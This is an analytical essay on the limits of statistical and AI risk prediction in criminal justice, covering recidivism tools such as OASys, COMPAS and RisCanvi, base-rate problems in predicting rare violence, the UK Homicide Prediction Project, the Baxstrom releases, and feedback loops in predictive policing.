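Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. The campaign group Statewatch, in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*, obtained figures showing that staff completed 9,420 assessments in a single week of January 2025. The database held more than seven million scores. One part of OASys uses age, gender, offence and previous sanctions to calculate the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. Other parts add an official's ratings of factors such as accommodation, drug misuse and "temper control". An official evaluation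 found that significantly fewer people reoffended than the scores had predicted. The scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing and prison type, so overestimates on this scale could deprive many people of some of their freedom. The Ministry of Justice planned to replace OASys in 2026.

### How much better methods add

Nearly all these tools rely on old-fashioned statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers have repeatedly looked for large gains from modern methods.

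The best-known test was of COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker, Equivant, discloses little about how it works. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of Florida defendants to people recruited online who had no particular expertise. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The majority vote of a group of these people was right about 67% of the time, as was a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

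Equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 facts about each person, when only six went into the risk score. Other researchers objected to the contest with humans. The participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which no judge does, and people did considerably worse in later studies without this feedback. They also saw only a few relevant facts, while a judge has to pick them out of police reports and victims' statements. These are good reasons to doubt that amateurs can match COMPAS in a real court. But neither objection rescues COMPAS from the two-factor formula, which had no feedback to learn from and did just as well. (The argument over how COMPAS treats Black and white defendants is a separate matter and turns largely on police data.)

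In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the US government's crime research agency, held an open competition with cash prizes, giving entrants the records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia and asking them to forecast each person's chance of arrest in each of the next three years. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compare the winning forecasts with much cruder ones. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the person is arrested and 0.49 if he isn't.

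For men in the first year, predicting a 50% chance of arrest for everyone gave an error score of 0.25, and predicting the average arrest rate gave 0.215. Looking up the arrest rate for each person's age, race and gender gave 0.210. The best entry scored 0.190, about a tenth lower than the crude lookup table.

The winning methods included neural networks and large combinations of decision trees. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025), by the agency's researchers, concluded that simpler models had done about as well and that the differences between winners had no practical importance. Seven teams used outside data, such as census figures, and one added maps of traffic and access to food. The extra data helped only slightly, but the areas used for location were too large for neighbourhood data to help much.

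Predictions about other parts of life have also been weak, even with richer data than criminal records. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American children would be doing at 15, using thousands of facts about each family collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in families' material hardship, and about a twentieth for outcomes such as eviction. A simple model with four factors did nearly as well.

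All these contests took place before language models became very capable, so newer tests are more informative. The largest, *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a survey, and others used government registers covering about six million people, with data on their incomes, homes, families and social networks going back to 1995.

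The organisers scored the entries with a measure called F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds (recall) with the share of its predicted parents who really have a child (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model, an ordinary combination of decision trees, had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, for an F1 of 0.59. One team fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written as text, and another used a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) designed for sequences of life events. Both models had an F1 of 0.57. Training on more than about 100,000 people made little difference.

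*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that turning register data into text helps with inconsistent codes, a problem in any government database. The conversion makes the data easier to use but adds no facts to them.

Tests on crime are smaller and their results are mixed. Zhang and Coston cite a comparison by Mallari and colleagues in which language models were generally worse at predicting recidivism than conventional models and people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve forecasts about defendants. It added nothing to the recorded facts, though the model was working from facts that predicted little themselves. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with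 LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports an encouraging result from a low-security correctional facility whose records were weak predictors of reoffending. Measures that AI derived from language exchanges there were a powerful predictor. That AI had new information, unlike the AI in the Dutch contest, which had the same registers as everyone else.

### Seventy-eight models and one prisoner

When many models are about equally accurate, a prison service could reasonably adopt any of them. A prisoner might then be high-risk under one model and low-risk under another that is about as accurate. Singh and Castillo used data from RisCanvi to measure how often this happens.

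Researchers first wrote a program that automatically applies Catalonia's legal definition of reoffending, which gave them outcomes for about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's developers had used. They then built new models and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. RisCanvi classified 71.5% of these people correctly, while predicting that nobody would return would have been right for 71%. It missed 84% of those who did return.

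Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here. It averages the success rates for people who return and people who don't, so guessing scores 50%. RisCanvi scored 55%, a simple points system 70%, and a complex machine-learning model that auditors had recommended as a replacement 71%. Better data evidently helped a lot, but the extra complexity added only one percentage point. Some of RisCanvi's low score may come from a badly placed cut-off, because balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as on how well the tool ranks people by risk.

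Singh and Castillo then collected 78 points systems of similar accuracy and fairness. On average, a pair of systems gave the same label to about 91% of the 1,881 people. All 78 gave the same label to nearly 70%, so the labels of the remaining 560 or so people depended on which system was used. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

This is less arbitrary than it could have been. If two models each misjudge 35% of people, as the simple ones did here, and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is wrong for 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46% of people, and they disagree about all of those people. Singh and Castillo observed disagreement for only 9%, so the models were mostly wrong about the same people. Studies of COMPAS data have found more disagreement, perhaps because their models did not have to meet the same conditions on fairness and on rewarding progress in prison. Even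 in Catalonia, the 78 models gave quite different weights to the same factors, so a prisoner who asked what had counted against him could get different explanations from models that gave him the same label.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models gives him, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the single points system, this reduced the share of harmless people flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy stayed almost the same, so the policy mainly shifts the harm caused by errors from prisoners to the public. That may well be the right choice when the state is deciding whether to keep someone locked up.

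### Missing facts and undecided events

There are two main explanations for why these forecasts stop improving. The file may lack facts that already exist, such as whether a man has gone back to his old friends. Or the outcome may depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as a bar fight months after his release. AI can help with missing facts if somebody collects them, but the data available when he leaves prison can't include a later fight.

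Different models fail on the same people, which suggests that researchers have got most of what they can out of the data. But more revealing data might exist, so this doesn't settle which explanation is right. The Dutch contest helps because it had both survey and register data. The survey asked people whether and when they planned to have a child. On the same group of people, the best survey model predicted better than the best register model, even though it had learned from about a thousand people instead of millions. Without the question about plans, the survey models did much worse, so much of what the registers lacked was something people already knew about themselves.

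Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the outcome depends on chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, plans and luck determined who had a child, with luck covering conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even a model given every factor except luck would reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best real survey model reached 0.76, so luck of this kind accounts for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score. The true share could be larger, because the simulation leaves out events such as couples breaking up.

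The same calculation would be hard to do for crime, which has no statistics comparable to the medical ones to supply the odds. Chance probably matters at least as much, since an arrest requires a person to commit a crime and the police to catch somebody for it. Asking people about their plans won't work either. A former prisoner told Statewatch that others had warned him not to be too open in his OASys assessment, because admitting to problems could hurt his chances of parole.

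Advanced AI could get around this by reading what people write and say when they aren't filling in a form. I expect that would raise accuracy, perhaps substantially, as it did in the correctional facility. But the state would have to watch people much more closely to get the data, and people might learn to guard their words in those settings too.

AI cannot remove uncertainty about events that are still undecided, but officials can wait for some of them to happen and then predict again. In the Georgia competition, the most useful facts for predicting the first year included age, gang membership and past felony arrests. For later years, entrants also had information about parole, and the share of time a person had been employed became one of the best predictors. For men, the winner's advantage over the crude lookup table rose from about 10% in the first year to 17% in the second, then fell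 back to 9% in the third. Some of that gain may be hindsight, because the employment figures were averages over the whole period of supervision, including time after the forecast.

White and colleagues recommend reassessing people throughout their time on parole. With AI, an agency could afford to do this every day, and a one-week forecast leaves much less time for unforeseen events than a five-year one. But an arrest is also much less likely in a single week, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

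## Why predictions of rare violence are mostly false alarms

Suppose a government screens a million people for a kind of attack that one person in 10,000 will commit (a base rate of 0.01%), so 100 of them are future attackers. The test flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 future attackers and 9,999 other people. About 0.9% of the 10,089 people flagged would have committed an attack, a percentage called the test's positive predictive value.

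This imaginary tool would have an AUC of about 0.95, far higher than that of any real tool in the previous section. Even if it also caught the ten attackers it missed, 100 of its 10,099 flags would be correct, which is still only 1%. Harmless people are so numerous that the 1% who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the attackers.

A flagged person is about ninety times as likely to attack as a person picked at random, but is still unlikely to do so because attacks are so rare.

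### How strong a flag has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this easier to see when it is written in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of future attackers that the test flags, divided by the share of harmless people it flags. Here it is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds that a person is a future attacker are 1 to 9,999 before a flag and 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, after it. For half the flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9,999. A test that caught 90% of attackers could then flag no more than one in about 11,000 harmless people.

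*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this rule to American defendants awaiting trial. In most places, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. The table gives the likelihood ratio a tool needs at several base rates. The last row extends Pollanen's formula to the million people above.

| Base rate | For 25% of flags to be right | For 50% | For 75% |
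|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |
| 0.01% | 3,333 | 9,999 | 29,997 |

Pollanen estimates that existing tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6 at the cut-offs officials use. He calculated the ratio for COMPAS from public records on 4,743 people it had scored in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had labelled 39.6% of the people who were later rearrested for violence as high risk for violence, compared with 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Under the records' broad definition of violence, 17.3% of all the people scored were rearrested, as were 47% of those flagged as high risk. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, only 12% of those flagged would be rearrested. A court would then have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention does prevent it.

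Better-calibrated scores wouldn't change this. Correcting the percentages leaves people in the same order, so a cut-off that flags the same people as before has the same likelihood ratio. Pollanen proves this for any adjustment that preserves the ranking.

The word "wall" is a little strong, because a tool's likelihood ratio isn't fixed. A court could raise the cut-off until the tool flagged only the most extreme cases, and a larger share of those flags would probably be right. Pollanen accepts this for the Public Safety Assessment, but says the tool would then flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

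Pollanen's base rates, like the arrest rates behind the PSA, also leave out the people judges jailed, so the true rate may be higher. He says this makes his analysis more conservative, which seems backwards, since a higher base rate would make the problem smaller than he calculated. His better answer is that even if the rate doubled from 3% to 6%, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16.

Psychiatrists have met the same difficulty in predicting violence by patients. Douglas Mossman, a forensic psychiatrist, described the apparent paradox that a reasonably accurate instrument may be of little practical use to a clinician deciding about a patient.

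### The Homicide Prediction Project

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police data could help the Probation Service predict serious violence by people it already supervised. The work became known as the Homicide Prediction Project. Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data* reports that it was later called "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment".

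In its reply to a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the Ministry of Justice said it wanted to find characteristics of offenders that raise the risk of homicide, try newer statistical methods, and learn how much prison, probation and police records each added. It described the work as "for research purposes only" and said that no assessment would affect anyone's passage through the justice system.

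Statewatch remained concerned because the project's documents, which it had obtained, also referred to "future operationalisation". An agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, and Statewatch reported that these included victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry had said that it took police data only on people in its study, all of whom had a conviction. The agreement also mentioned "health markers", such as records of self-harm and addiction, which officials expected to be strong predictors.

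The ministry published its results in December 2025 in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) took 274,811 people with a conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015, and tried to predict which of them would be convicted of serious violence in the next nine years. They chose a long period to have more offenders to find. They also counted offences other than homicide that cause death or serious harm. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year but over 4,600 convictions under a definition of this kind. Even so, the base rate over nine years was only 4.2%.

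Setchi and colleagues report that when their best models flagged somebody, they were right about 20% of the time for men and 7% for women. On people the models had not seen before, the figures were 18% for men and 4.5% for women, though the figure for women is uncertain because the test group contained few of them. With base rates of 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women, these test results imply likelihood ratios of about 4.7 and 2.4. The ministry had over 1,500 variables to choose from, but these ratios are in the same range that Pollanen found for American tools. For half of the flags on men to be right, the ratio would have to be about 21.

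The clearest warning sign for men was violence in prison, particularly against staff. Men under 25 who had assaulted staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The average rate was 4.2%, so even at four times that rate, about five out of six of these men did not. No health variable was among the hundred best predictors for men, though the health data were limited and often self-reported. Two police forces supplied 244 more variables on about 8% of the people in the study, but adding them did not improve the main model, probably because they repeated information it already included.

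Predicting murder would be much harder. Of the people charged with serious offences while on probation in 2022/23, courts had convicted 60 of murder by September 2024. If the Probation Service supervised about as many people as were in the study, that is roughly one murder for every 4,600 people in a year. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 would be right about one time in 900. This calculation is rough, but no plausible correction would produce a usable list of future murderers.

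The ministry describes the work as research, which seems accurate for this model. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison behaviour to the tools that staff use on real people, and they encourage police forces to build their own predictors. They suggest starting with convicted people, and say the results might support research into models for people with no convictions. Serious violence is presumably rarer in that group, so a flag would have to be even stronger evidence to be right as often.

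### Errors that leave no trace

If the government detained all 10,089 people flagged in the opening example and none of them attacked anyone, officials couldn't tell how many attacks they had prevented. They would see the same result whether everyone detained would have attacked someone or no one would have. A man among the 9,999 wrongly flagged could truthfully say that he would have hurt nobody, but he couldn't prove it, because his good behaviour in custody might be due to the detention itself.

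A mistaken release is much easier to see than a mistaken detention. When police in England and Wales charge someone on probation with murder, rape or another very serious offence, the Probation Service reviews whether its staff supervised the person properly. It received 579 notifications of such charges in 2022/23. No comparable event triggers a review when officials detain a man who would never have committed murder. Officials are therefore often and painfully reminded of the danger of releasing people but almost never of the danger of holding them, so those who learn from experience will become more cautious every year, whatever the true error rate.

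Prevention can also make correct predictions look like false alarms. Setchi and colleagues point out that the people considered riskiest already get more supervision and support. If a probation officer talks a man out of revenge, the records will show a false alarm even though the flag was correct. Any study of supervised people will count some correct flags as errors in this way. Nobody knows how many, and an agency can always defend its forecasts by assuming there are a lot.

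Testing experts' predictions of violence requires releasing the people they consider dangerous and seeing what they do. Governments are understandably unwilling to run that experiment, but a few courts have brought it about by ruling that such people were being held unlawfully.

### When courts forced the doors open

Johnnie Baxstrom was convicted of assault in Rochester, New York, and went to prison in 1959 or shortly before for at most three years. In 1961 officials decided that he was mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a hospital run by the prison department. His sentence expired that December, but he stayed because psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. He began petitioning for release in 1962. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, since other people facing commitment could have a jury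 decide their cases. A jury freed him in May. He died about two weeks later, during epileptic seizures.

The ruling obliged New York to move 967 other patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 ordinary mental hospitals, where the staff were afraid of them. According to *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, there were no significant problems. Within the year, the hospitals had released over 200 of them and certified only seven as too dangerous to keep in an ordinary hospital.

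Steadman (1973), in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, followed the same patients for longer. Henry Steadman, of New York's mental health department, and his team examined the records of all 47 women and a random sample of 199 of the 920 men. After four and a half years, half of the patients were still in ordinary hospitals, about a third were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 26 of the 967 had ever returned to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the sample, 20% had a record of assault, in hospital or outside, during the first four years.

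The hospitals had released 121 people in the sample, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them (17%) and courts convicted nine (7%). The three felony convictions were for grand larceny, possessing a dangerous weapon and robbery.

Steadman could not find a good way to pick out the troublesome patients, even with hindsight. He scored each patient's criminal history from 0 to 15. The men who returned to secure hospitals averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men, yet over 90% of patients with a score of 9 or more never went back. When only 2.7% of a group will do something, even a score that tends to be higher for those people will mostly flag people who won't do it.

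He also looked at 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Only 6% of them had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the patients the psychiatrists had held back. Among patients later released, police arrested 12% of the approved group and 17% of the group held back. The psychiatrists may have had some ability to tell who was more dangerous, but the approved patients were about ten years older, and age alone could explain the difference. At best, the psychiatrists' predictions were like those of the statistical tools, better than chance but wrong about most of the people held back.

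This is good evidence about those patients but a poor guide to others. They were about 47 years old on average and had spent 14 years continuously in hospitals for the criminally insane, so many were probably past the age at which they had been dangerous. Half never left hospital during the study, which limited the harm they could do to the public. Women made up a fifth of the sample but only a twentieth of the patients, which probably lowered the arrest figures a little. The psychiatrists' predictions were also only implicit in their refusal to approve these people for transfer, and they hadn't each written down a forecast that anyone could check.

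Steadman warned against generalising. When the director of one of the secure hospitals assumed that he wanted all such places closed, he replied that he had not meant that. Later figures support his caution. *Follow-up after Release of Insanity Acquittees, Mentally Disordered Offenders, and Convicted Felons* found that, within five years of release, police had rearrested 54.3% of people acquitted as insane, 65.4% of ordinary prisoners and 73.3% of mentally disordered prisoners who had been transferred to hospital. These figures count arrests for any offence, which are far more common than serious violence, but they rule out the idea that people leaving secure institutions are generally harmless.

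Pennsylvania also released patients en masse in 1971, after a federal court held that the state had unconstitutionally committed them to a maximum-security hospital. In *The Criminally Insane*, Thornberry and Jacoby studied the 586 people released, known as the Dixon patients after the case, using hospital and police records and interviews with the patients. Nobody had officially declared these patients cured, so their release tested the assumption that had kept them there, that such patients are extraordinarily violent. Thornberry and Jacoby used the release to challenge that assumption. Like the New York study, theirs concerns people leaving old-fashioned institutions, so it provides little evidence about a young man whom a court is considering for detention today.

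German cases are harder to interpret. In *M v Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against retroactively extending a man's preventive detention beyond the ten-year limit that had applied when he was sentenced. German courts then had to reconsider the detention of others in his position, and police watched some of the men the courts released around the clock. If a man under that surveillance commits no crime, the forecast may have been wrong or the surveillance may have prevented a crime, and arrest figures can't show which.

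### Cheap responses and second tests

Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that flags can be worth acting on even when most are wrong. In the opening example, there are 111 false alarms for each attacker found. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if preventing one attack does more good than 111 unnecessary interventions do harm. A murder is easily worse than 111 short conversations with a social worker, but much less obviously worse than 111 people each spending a year in prison. Pollanen accepts that his results don't rule out using forecasts for measures that leave people free.

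But the calculation has to include how well the visits work. If they stop one attack in ten, visiting all 10,089 people prevents nine attacks, or one for about every 1,100 visits. That could still be worthwhile, but the test's accuracy can't show whether visits prevent attacks, so the case for them needs separate evidence.

Another reply is to screen in stages, as doctors do. The first test flags 90 attackers and 9,999 others, which raises the base rate from 0.01% to 0.9% in that group. A second test of the same quality, given only to them, would flag 81 of the attackers and about 100 of the others, so 45% of its flags would be right. A third test would leave 73 attackers and one innocent person. Screening in three stages seems to solve the problem of false alarms completely, though it misses 27 attackers instead of ten.

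Combining tests works only if they make their mistakes about different people. Their likelihood ratios multiply when the tests are independent, given what the person will in fact do. If the second test repeats the first, it flags the same 10,089 people and adds no information. Real tools are much closer to repeating each other than to being independent. The 78 Catalan models mostly misjudged the same prisoners, and the local police records in the ministry's study seem to have duplicated facts that its model already included.

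Doctors check whether a suspicious scan is a false alarm by taking a biopsy, which shows whether a tumour is present. Investigators can look for similarly direct evidence when a person is planning an attack, since he may have bought a weapon, copied a key or told a friend. But much violence is unplanned, and a man who will lose his temper next spring has made no preparations for investigators to find now.

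The second stage also harms innocent people. In the example, investigators would have to examine 9,999 harmless people closely enough to clear them, and searching someone's messages is much more intrusive than calculating a risk score from an old file.

### What AI would have to achieve

Predicting violence would be easiest for AI among people who already have criminal records. For the men in the ministry's study, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 21, between four and five times what the best model reached. For American defendants with a 3% base rate, it would need a ratio of 32, while current tools reach 2 to 6. It could reach 32 by catching 60% of those who will be violent while wrongly flagging fewer than 2% of the rest. Screening the general public for something as rare as the attack in the opening example would require a ratio of about 10,000.

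Better analysis of the same records is unlikely to achieve even the first of these. The modern methods beat ordinary logistic regression on the ministry's data by a statistically detectable but trivial margin. An AI system would need new evidence that is independent of the criminal record and much more common among people who will be violent than among people who are only angry, poor or unwell. Such evidence often exists for planned attacks, and a system that read everybody's messages might find it. Pollanen foresees that his results could encourage more invasive data collection, which he opposes.

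Continual monitoring would make prediction even harder. A rate of 4.5% over nine years is about one in 10,000 per week, so a system that tried to predict which convicted men would commit serious violence this week would face the same odds as in the screening of a million people. Strong new evidence, such as a threat against a named person followed by the purchase of a knife, could overcome those odds, but a slightly worse mood or a missed appointment could not.

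It would also be hard to show that a system was good enough. To be confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless person in 11,000, researchers would have to try it on more than 30,000 people and leave anyone it flagged alone to see whether they attacked. Measuring how many attackers it catches would take far more people, since even a million would include only a hundred attackers. Researchers can avoid the danger of waiting by testing on old records, as the ministry did. But the two police forces supplied much less data than the ministry had expected, mainly because of rules on how long they may keep personal information.

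## How police data feed back into predictions

Most of the tools described so far learn from arrests and convictions. An arrest usually means that somebody broke the law, but it also depends on the police looking for crime. If they look harder in one place than another, they will record more crime there, even if people in both places behave the same way.

Suppose a city has two districts of equal size. District A has 1.2 crimes for every crime in district B, so A has 54.5% of the crime. The police start by splitting their patrols evenly. The crime they record in each district depends on how much there is and how long they spend looking, so A has 54.5% of the recorded crime in the first round. The department then gives A 54.5% of its patrols, which is the share that its crime would justify.

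The trouble starts when the department does this again. A now has 1.2 times as much crime as B and 1.2 times as many patrols, so officers record 1.44 crimes there for each one in B. A's share of patrols rises to 59%, and a round later to 63%. If s is A's share in one round, its share in the next is

1.2s / (1.2s + 1 − s)

Each round multiplies the ratio of A's patrols to B's by 1.2. After ten rounds A gets 86% of the patrols and after twenty it gets 97%, though nobody in either district has changed their behaviour.

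The records can also mislead the police when crime rates are equal. If the police began with 70% of their patrols in A, that area would have 70% of the recorded crime in every later round, and the department would see its original guess confirmed each time. This can continue without any officer being prejudiced, although prejudice may well explain the original 70%.

### Back to the same streets

PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities used to decide where to send patrols, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates a place's crime rate at time t as

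μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the place's background rate. Each earlier crime, recorded at time tᵢ, adds a boost. The boost's size depends on θ, and ω sets how fast it fades. The formula doesn't account for how many officers were around to record each crime, though the company said that leaving out race eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the published version of this algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crimes in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared its predictions with an estimate, from public health surveys, of where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they assumed that extra patrols would find extra crimes, the algorithm kept targeting the same places, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

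Lum and Isaac's study didn't use any predictions that PredPol had made for a real police force, as The Markup (2021) points out. PredPol also told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, but by giving that reason the company accepted Lum and Isaac's point about the data. Others asked whether the findings still applied, since PredPol learned from crime reports and not arrests. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports too.

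Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the feedback loop follows from the prediction method. They modelled two districts as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If the districts have equal crime rates, the split of patrols between them settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on chance. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ, all the patrols end up in the district with more crime, even if an officer's chance of finding a crime is 11% there and 10% in the other district.

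That result is about the very long run. If the police never deleted old records and started with a hundred from each district, they would have to record trillions of crimes before the 11% district got ten times as many patrols as the other. Patrols become concentrated much faster if the program deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. One area had 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug use, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all the patrols.

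Reports from residents greatly reduce the error, because people call the police about burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but their formula suggests that it can be small. If reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the busier Oakland area should get about 60% of the patrols instead of 100%. In the example with districts A and B, A's share should settle at 57%, close to the correct 54.5%. This supports PredPol's decision to use only crimes that victims report, though in Ensign and colleagues' simulations the PredPol algorithm still seemed prone to the feedback loop when reports were included. The formula also assumes that residents everywhere are equally willing to call the police, and there is considerable evidence that they are not.

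The proposed correction discards some of the crimes officers discover. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the program ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split. Survey statisticians get the same result by keeping every record but giving less weight to those from areas they sampled more heavily.

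To correct crime records for patrol hours, a department needs accurate patrol logs and must send officers to every district at least occasionally. It also has to assume that an hour of patrol uncovers the same share of crime everywhere. If officers search teenagers in one district and chat with shopkeepers in another, the records won't be comparable even after the correction.

### Harcourt's ratchet

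Harcourt made a similar argument about groups of people before programs like PredPol existed. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he says that profiling produces a "ratchet effect", a growing gap between a group's share of offending and its share of those punished. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, illustrates this with police who stop young Black men more often because they think these men are more likely to deal drugs. The police then catch more young Black dealers, treat their arrest figures as evidence about who deals drugs, and stop young Black men even more often.

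Correcting the forecast would stop the gap from growing but would not close it. If the police in the example keep A's patrols at 54.5%, matching its share of crime, officers will still make 59% of their discoveries there. They will be 1.2 times as likely to catch someone who commits a crime in A as someone who commits the same crime in B. Those arrests then affect individual risk scores. On the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool described earlier, a misdemeanor conviction and a pending charge together add four of a possible 13 points, so two people who have behaved identically can differ by four points because one lives on a street with more patrols.

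Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, warns that the ratchet also harms people's work, education and family lives. He was arguing against progressives who hoped risk tools would reduce the prison population. These tools rely mainly on criminal history, which he calls "a proxy for race", so he thinks they will unquestionably worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the result also depends on how judges would treat the same defendants without a score.

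### More seizures and more crime

Harcourt also argues that accurate profiling can increase crime. The economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd had modelled police who search drivers from whichever group is most likely to be carrying drugs. In their model, drivers in that group respond by carrying drugs less often, until searches of every group succeed equally often. Harcourt objected that police should aim to reduce crime, which is a different goal from a high success rate.

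Let C_A and C_B be the number of crimes that groups A and B commit, which depend on the number of searches each group faces, s_A and s_B. If the police can carry out only a fixed number of searches, then

total crime = C_A(s_A) + C_B(s_B), with s_A + s_B fixed

effect of moving one search from B to A ≈ C_A′(s_A) − C_B′(s_B)

C_A′ is the change in A's crimes from one more search, and is normally negative. Total crime therefore falls only if the extra search deters more crime in A than the lost search deterred in B.

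Suppose police find drugs on 20% of the drivers they search in A and 10% of those they search in B. If they move 100 searches from B to A, they find drugs on ten more drivers, so their reported figures improve. But if the extra searches lead three drivers in A to stop carrying drugs, and eight in B start because they expect to get away with it, five more drivers are carrying drugs than before. To notice this increase, the police would need to know how many of the drivers they don't search carry drugs.

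Economists usually express such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in crime for a 1% change in searches. If the police start by searching both groups at the same rate, and A's offending rate is 1.2 times B's, profiling A reduces crime unless A's elasticity is less than 83% of B's (1/1.2). A higher offending rate therefore favours profiling but doesn't settle the question by itself. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, suggests that a minority might have a low elasticity because its members may have few ways to earn money legally, so a greater risk of arrest changes their choices less.

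Nobody seems to know the elasticities in the controversial cases. Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches don't measure them. Shalizi concludes that there is no reason to think profiling helps in any of these cases, but without the elasticities there is also no reason to think it backfires. Peter Moskos found Harcourt's argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice". The calculation also leaves out incapacitation. Jail would prevent some of the ten extra drivers from committing further crimes.

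Yoram Margalioth makes the economist's case against Harcourt in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008). He argues that profiling is always efficient if the police do it properly, presumably because police who knew how each group responded could use that knowledge. He also thinks the ratchet rests on two doubtful assumptions, that searches deter nobody and that police shift only gradually towards the higher-offending group. If nobody were deterred, the gradual shift would be an obvious mistake, because police would catch the most criminals by targeting only that group from the start.

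Barnes reports that Harcourt later conceded part of this, accepting that the ratchet is not consistent with rational behaviour. I don't think the concession weakens his argument much. A department would make this mistake if it updated its forecasts from its own arrests without allowing for where its officers had been, as happens in Ensign and colleagues' urn model. The ratchet can operate even if searches deter A's members slightly, because A's offending then hardly falls and the gap can keep growing. Profiling is also most likely to increase crime in that situation, so Harcourt's two arguments are more compatible than they first appear.

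In *Against Prevention?* (2008), Yoav Sapir, an Israeli public defender, thought Harcourt had not gone far enough. He pointed out that psychiatrists also rely on facts such as work history and marital status, so their judgments can disadvantage the same groups. He also asked why the state shouldn't hold dangerous people for longer if predictions do work, and answered that it is wrong to make people suffer for their traits instead of their acts. A state that rejects this principle has no reason to wait for a crime and might as well assess the whole population.

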